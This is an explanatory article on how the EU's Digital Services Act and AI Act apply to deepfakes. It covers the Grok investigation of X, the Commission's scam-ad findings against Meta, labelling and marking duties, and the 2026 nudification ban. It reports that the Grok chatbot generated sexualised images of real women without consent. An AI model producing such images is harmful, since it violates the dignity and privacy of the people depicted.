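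In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-made content still on xAI's Grok platform, which raises doubts about how far the January promises went.

### Why Grok's place in X's service matters

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), which summarises a forthcoming study, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle reports that none of X's three published annual risk assessments mentions Grok or assesses it as a risk. She also found that X interpreted the protection of minors narrowly, mostly as checking users' ages and controlling their access to the platform. One assessment describes child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classes its spread as a "low risk item".

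X's omission of Grok from the reports is a breach only if Grok belonged in them. The DSA requires a very large platform to assess the risks of its service "and its related systems", and Vergnolle concludes that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. On that reading, X should have included Grok. X's duties as a platform apply directly to any variant that is part of its service, and X must also assess and reduce the risks that a related system brings to the platform.

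If X could show that Grok is a separate product, made by another company, that merely publishes on X, the Commission would have a much weaker claim that X should have tested the generator. It could still examine how X handles the images once they are online. That separation looks hard to show for the Grok that answers users inside X. The Commission also describes Grok as a tool "developed by the provider of X", although xAI makes it. That wording bears on the dispute already before the EU's General Court about which of Musk's companies count as the provider.

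The separate Grok app, which the January restrictions did not cover, is a harder case. The Commission could supervise the app directly if it were large enough. It has already put ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, as Law360 reported in *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Grok is probably too small. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025, and more than half of them would have to be in the EU to reach the 45 million threshold.

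Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the case to define "related system", so that platforms cannot leave integrated services out of their reports at will. The Commission receives these reports and could itself have noticed the gap she found.

Regulators can also act under data protection law, which does not depend on what counts as a related system under the DSA. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February 2026 into whether X had lawfully processed the personal data of the people in the pictures and had built in safeguards from the start.

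The opening of proceedings appears to be the latest formal step in the Grok case. Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months later. In its first case against X, the Commission sent preliminary findings within seven months, but those concerned simpler breaches.

### The findings against Meta

On the day Vergnolle's article appeared, the Commission published preliminary findings from an investigation of Meta opened in April 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam advertisements generated billions of impressions in the EU. An impression is one display of an advertisement, so the number of people who saw the advertisements is smaller.

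Scammers repeatedly used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and falsely suggest that these people had profited from an investment. Users who clicked usually landed on a fraudulent page that might ask for payment details. The Commission cites this as an example of a tactic that Meta did not sufficiently assess. Its objections also cover ordinary scams, so they do not depend on the deepfakes.

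The Commission also faults Meta for doing too little to detect fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, often automatically, and for giving users inadequate tools to report them. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, which the Commission takes as a sign that the company failed to learn from experience. The Commission suggests that Meta verify its advertisers' identities, train its human reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks.

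Virkkunen said that people should be able to use Facebook and Instagram "without the fear of being scammed" and that Meta "needs to step up its efforts". Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to the Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

Both cases concern risk assessments, which the Commission has been challenging more often. Sarah K (2026) points out in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for CCDH, that the Commission had already called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on its platforms "incomplete and arbitrary". Meta identified the scam risk but, in the Commission's view, analysed it badly and did too little about it. X, on Vergnolle's reading, left Grok out of its reports altogether. An omission is easier to prove than a poor analysis, provided the Commission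 can show that Grok belonged in the reports.

X is also more closely involved in making the harmful content. Meta sells advertising space to scammers who supply their own deepfakes, whereas Grok made the sexual images and posted them on X. That should make it easier to show that the risk came from X's design.

The Commission took 31 months after opening the Meta case to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements. At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings on Grok in August 2028.

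## How do the Digital Services Act and the AI Act divide the work on deepfakes?

A company that builds an image generator into its own social network has duties as a platform under the DSA and as a provider under the AI Act. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses the system under its own authority.

The AI Act usually places no duties on a private person who makes a deepfake, because its definition of a deployer leaves out "personal non-professional activity". That person may still be committing a crime under national law. A campaign team or a company counts as a deployer.

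The AI Act also doesn't change the DSA's liability rules. A platform is still not liable for a user's illegal post if it doesn't know about the post, or if it acts quickly once it does.

### Who supervises AI inside a large platform

The original AI Act of 2024 dealt with its overlap with the DSA in recital 118 of its preamble. AI embedded in a very large online platform is subject to the DSA's risk rules, and the "corresponding" duties in the AI Act count as fulfilled unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This spares a company from assessing the same risk twice. The recital should not excuse a practice that the AI Act bans, since the DSA has no corresponding duty.

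The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, keeps that order. It makes the platform's DSA risk assessment, risk measures and audit the "first point of entry" for examining AI embedded in the platform. But the Commission's AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

The amendment also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many of the systems that matter most for deepfakes:

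| AI system | Who enforces the AI Act against its provider |
| --- | --- |
| A chatbot built into a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the same company or group that developed the underlying general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and banking |
| An app built on another company's model, outside the largest platforms | National authorities |

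Grok falls under the AI Office for two reasons. It is built into X, and xAI developed both the chatbot and the model. The second reason also applies to the separate Grok app, which is probably too small for the DSA's strictest rules. National authorities remain responsible for outside deployers, such as an advertising agency that uses Grok. If they suspect the provider of breaking the rules, they can ask the AI Office to act, and it must tell them within four months whether it will.

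The AI Office's procedure closely resembles the DSA's, from preliminary findings to daily penalties. But the AI Office can also withdraw an AI system from the market, a more direct power than the Commission has to block a platform under the DSA.

Both laws are enforced from within the Commission, but officials may use information from a DSA case in an AI Act case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. X could therefore refuse to let the AI Office use what X has handed over about Grok under the DSA. The AI Office could demand the same documents under its own powers, so the restriction would probably delay its work more than it would limit its evidence.

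### Standalone chatbots

The Commission has designated one standalone chatbot, ChatGPT, under the DSA. On 31 August 2026 it classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which made it subject to the Act's strictest rules. This category has the same size threshold and much the same risk duties as very large platforms. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that no chatbot had received the status before. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

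The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people use ChatGPT in other ways. It is unclear whether the duties extend to the ordinary chat function, though Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating it as a "related system" of the search engine. Vergnolle's analysis of Grok depends on the same term.

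Whether the chat function counts as a related system matters for deepfakes because a user can ask the chatbot for a fake picture of a politician without searching the web. If it doesn't count, OpenAI may be able to leave most image generation out of its DSA risk assessment. The AI Act would still apply to image generation, with the AI Office in charge.

### Labels and hidden marks

Article 50 of the AI Act contains two separate duties on AI-made content:

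- A deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or altered it. People must be able to see or hear this clearly, at the latest when they first encounter the content. For evident satire, art or fiction, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.
- A provider must mark the output of its system in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-made. This applies to text as well as images, audio and video, but not to tools that only help with standard editing.

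The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and so has the marking duty for systems launched from that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to start marking. The Commission had originally proposed 2 February 2027, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that deployers of deepfakes got no extra time.

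Viewers cannot see a machine-readable mark, but a platform can scan for it and add a visible label. Under the original AI Act, one purpose of marking is to help very large platforms meet their DSA duty to reduce the risks of manipulated content, especially to elections. However, a mark stored in a file's metadata is lost when someone takes a screenshot. Providers must make their marks robust only as far as is technically feasible, taking cost into account.

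The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, from June 2026, and the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, from July, explain how to comply. Companies choose whether to sign the code, which covers marking AI-generated content and labelling deepfakes. The Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", so a company cannot use its signature as proof of compliance. The Commission can replace the code with binding common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

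*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark content at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Systems meant to influence voters

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. Tools that only help a campaign with its logistics are exempt.

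Most deepfakes fall outside this category because of the word "intended". A general chatbot does not become high-risk because a campaign uses it to fake a video of an opponent, but a service sold for sending voters personalised AI messages would probably be high-risk.

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so they will not apply during France's presidential election in spring 2027. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to launch early. Until the duties begin, the EU has to rely mostly on Article 50 and the DSA's election duties.

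### How the nudification ban came about

In January 2026, as sexual images generated by Grok spread on X, Virkkunen said that the AI Act's prohibitions could be relevant. The prohibitions in force at the time fit the case poorly. They covered AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm, but they concern people whose behaviour the system distorts. A stranger can use an app to undress a woman in a photograph even if she has never used the app herself.

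The Commission's Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025 was mainly about postponing and simplifying duties and contained no such ban. Parliament and the national governments added it after the Grok images appeared. Spain proposed a ban in the Council, where the governments negotiate. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the law, according to its comments in a Council of the EU document. The Council added the ban to its position on 13 March, after Parliament had backed a similar one, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *European Council Adds AI Nudification Ban to AI Act Proposal* (2026).

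The two sides reached a deal on 7 May. The European Commission welcomed it as a simplification for business and a protection for citizens in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who steered the law through Parliament, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" in a statement republished in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

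The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A day later, Virkkunen promised Parliament effective enforcement, as Πιτσιλλούδης reported. The Commission's explanation of the ban is still a draft. A consultation on it runs until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore have to comply before they know exactly how the Commission interprets the law.

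### What the ban prohibits

The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". It also covers child sexual abuse material, with an exception for legitimate work such as police investigations and safety testing.

A provider breaks the ban by offering a system in either of these situations:

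- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

A deployer breaks it only by using a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material". An accidental result does not count.

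The rule on missing safeguards has the widest reach, because it applies to general image generators whose makers never advertised nudification. The preamble's suggested measures include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. One user getting past a filter once is therefore weak evidence of a breach, much weaker than a simple request that works repeatedly.

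The narrow definition of intimate parts includes the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The preamble excludes realistic, partially nude images that do not reveal these parts. Many of the Grok images showed people in bikinis or underwear. A tool that could make only images like these would probably not break the new ban, even if the images were humiliating.

The AI Act's maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky notes, it is whichever is lower. The DSA's maximum is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

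### One image under both laws

Suppose a very large social network has a chatbot made by a company in the same group. A user asks the chatbot for a realistic nude image of a real politician, gets one and posts it.

| Step | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network adds the chatbot | The provider needs adequate safeguards against such images | The platform must assess the risks before launch and reduce them |
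| The user asks for the image | A private user has no duty; a professional user breaks the ban | No separate duty |
| The chatbot makes the image | The provider must mark the file, and may have broken the ban | The platform may have done too little about a known risk |
| The user posts the image | A professional user must also disclose that it is a deepfake | The platform must deal with reports of illegal content and limit the risk of its spread |

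The AI Office would enforce the AI Act against the provider, and the Commission's DSA team would examine the platform's risk assessment. Labelling the picture as AI-made would not help anyone, because it would not replace consent.

A private user who creates a deepfake may not face a regulator under either act. Such users fall under national criminal law, which still varies between member states. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state to make it a crime by June 2027 to publish fake sexually explicit images of people where this is likely to cause serious harm.

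The politician can report the post, and the platform must decide on the report in a timely way. But as Shultz and colleagues point out, neither the DSA nor the Omnibus sets a fixed deadline for removal, whereas new American and British rules require it within 48 hours. An image can reach a large audience well before a platform's delay breaks EU law.

If the chatbot puts the politician in a bikini instead, the ban probably doesn't apply, and most of the remaining obligations come from the DSA. The platform still has to assess the risks and handle reports, whether or not the picture is illegal under national law.

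Suppose a campaign team uses the chatbot to make a realistic video of a rival promising to cut pensions, and labels it as AI-generated. The ban does not apply. The team is a deployer and has met its disclosure duty, while the provider still has to mark the file. Even with the label, the rival could sue for defamation where national law allows it. The platform must consider the risk to the election, and the Commission's election guidelines advise it to keep the label attached when people share the video. If a private supporter made the same video at home, the AI Act would not require a visible label, so the platform would depend on the hidden mark or its own detection.

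A small nudification site run from outside the EU presents the reverse problem. The legal case is simple, because the site exists to make such images. Under the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act also covers providers who offer AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. But if the site runs on another company's model, enforcement falls to national authorities, who must first find an operator who may be anonymous and have no assets in Europe. A site with €1 million in annual turnover would risk a fine of at most €70,000, and the DSA adds little against a site that small.

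Authorities may achieve more by acting against the large services that lead people to nudification sites. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a site once authorities have seized it, and app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they serve. They also want the ban to cover "gateway" pages, which put a politician's name beside a link to a nudification app. Such a page may neither provide nor use an AI system, in which case the present ban would not cover it.

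### Did the EU need a new ban?

McNamara called the measure "an outright ban" on nudification apps. That is accurate for apps built to create nude images, but general image generators can stay on the market if their safeguards are good enough. Lawmakers think an explicit prohibition would protect victims and make clear to companies what they must do.

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the prohibitions were rushed and inserted through the wrong process, because Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for reviewing the list of banned practices. The unfinished guidelines support the complaint about haste. A review would have allowed more time to consider bikini images and gateway pages, but any new prohibition would still have needed an amending law and so would probably have arrived later.

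A more basic objection is that the EU already had laws it could have enforced. This is largely right for Grok on X, because the Commission could have used its DSA powers before the images spread. The ban does not speed up that case, and it cannot apply to images that Grok made in January. If the Commission treats the ban as its answer to Grok, it will be using it to make up for slow enforcement of the DSA.

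The objection is much weaker for a standalone nudification app. The DSA's risk duties do not cover a small app, and criminal law mostly targets people who make or share particular images. Data protection law could apply to the photographs, but a regulator would have to build a case about how the app processed them. Now the authority can act against the app itself, without waiting for a victim to find an image and report it.

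The new ban therefore fills a gap, mainly among small providers that national authorities supervise. Virkkunen's promise of effective enforcement can cover only the AI Office's share. In October, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, called on the member states to enforce the ban, The Brussels Times reported.
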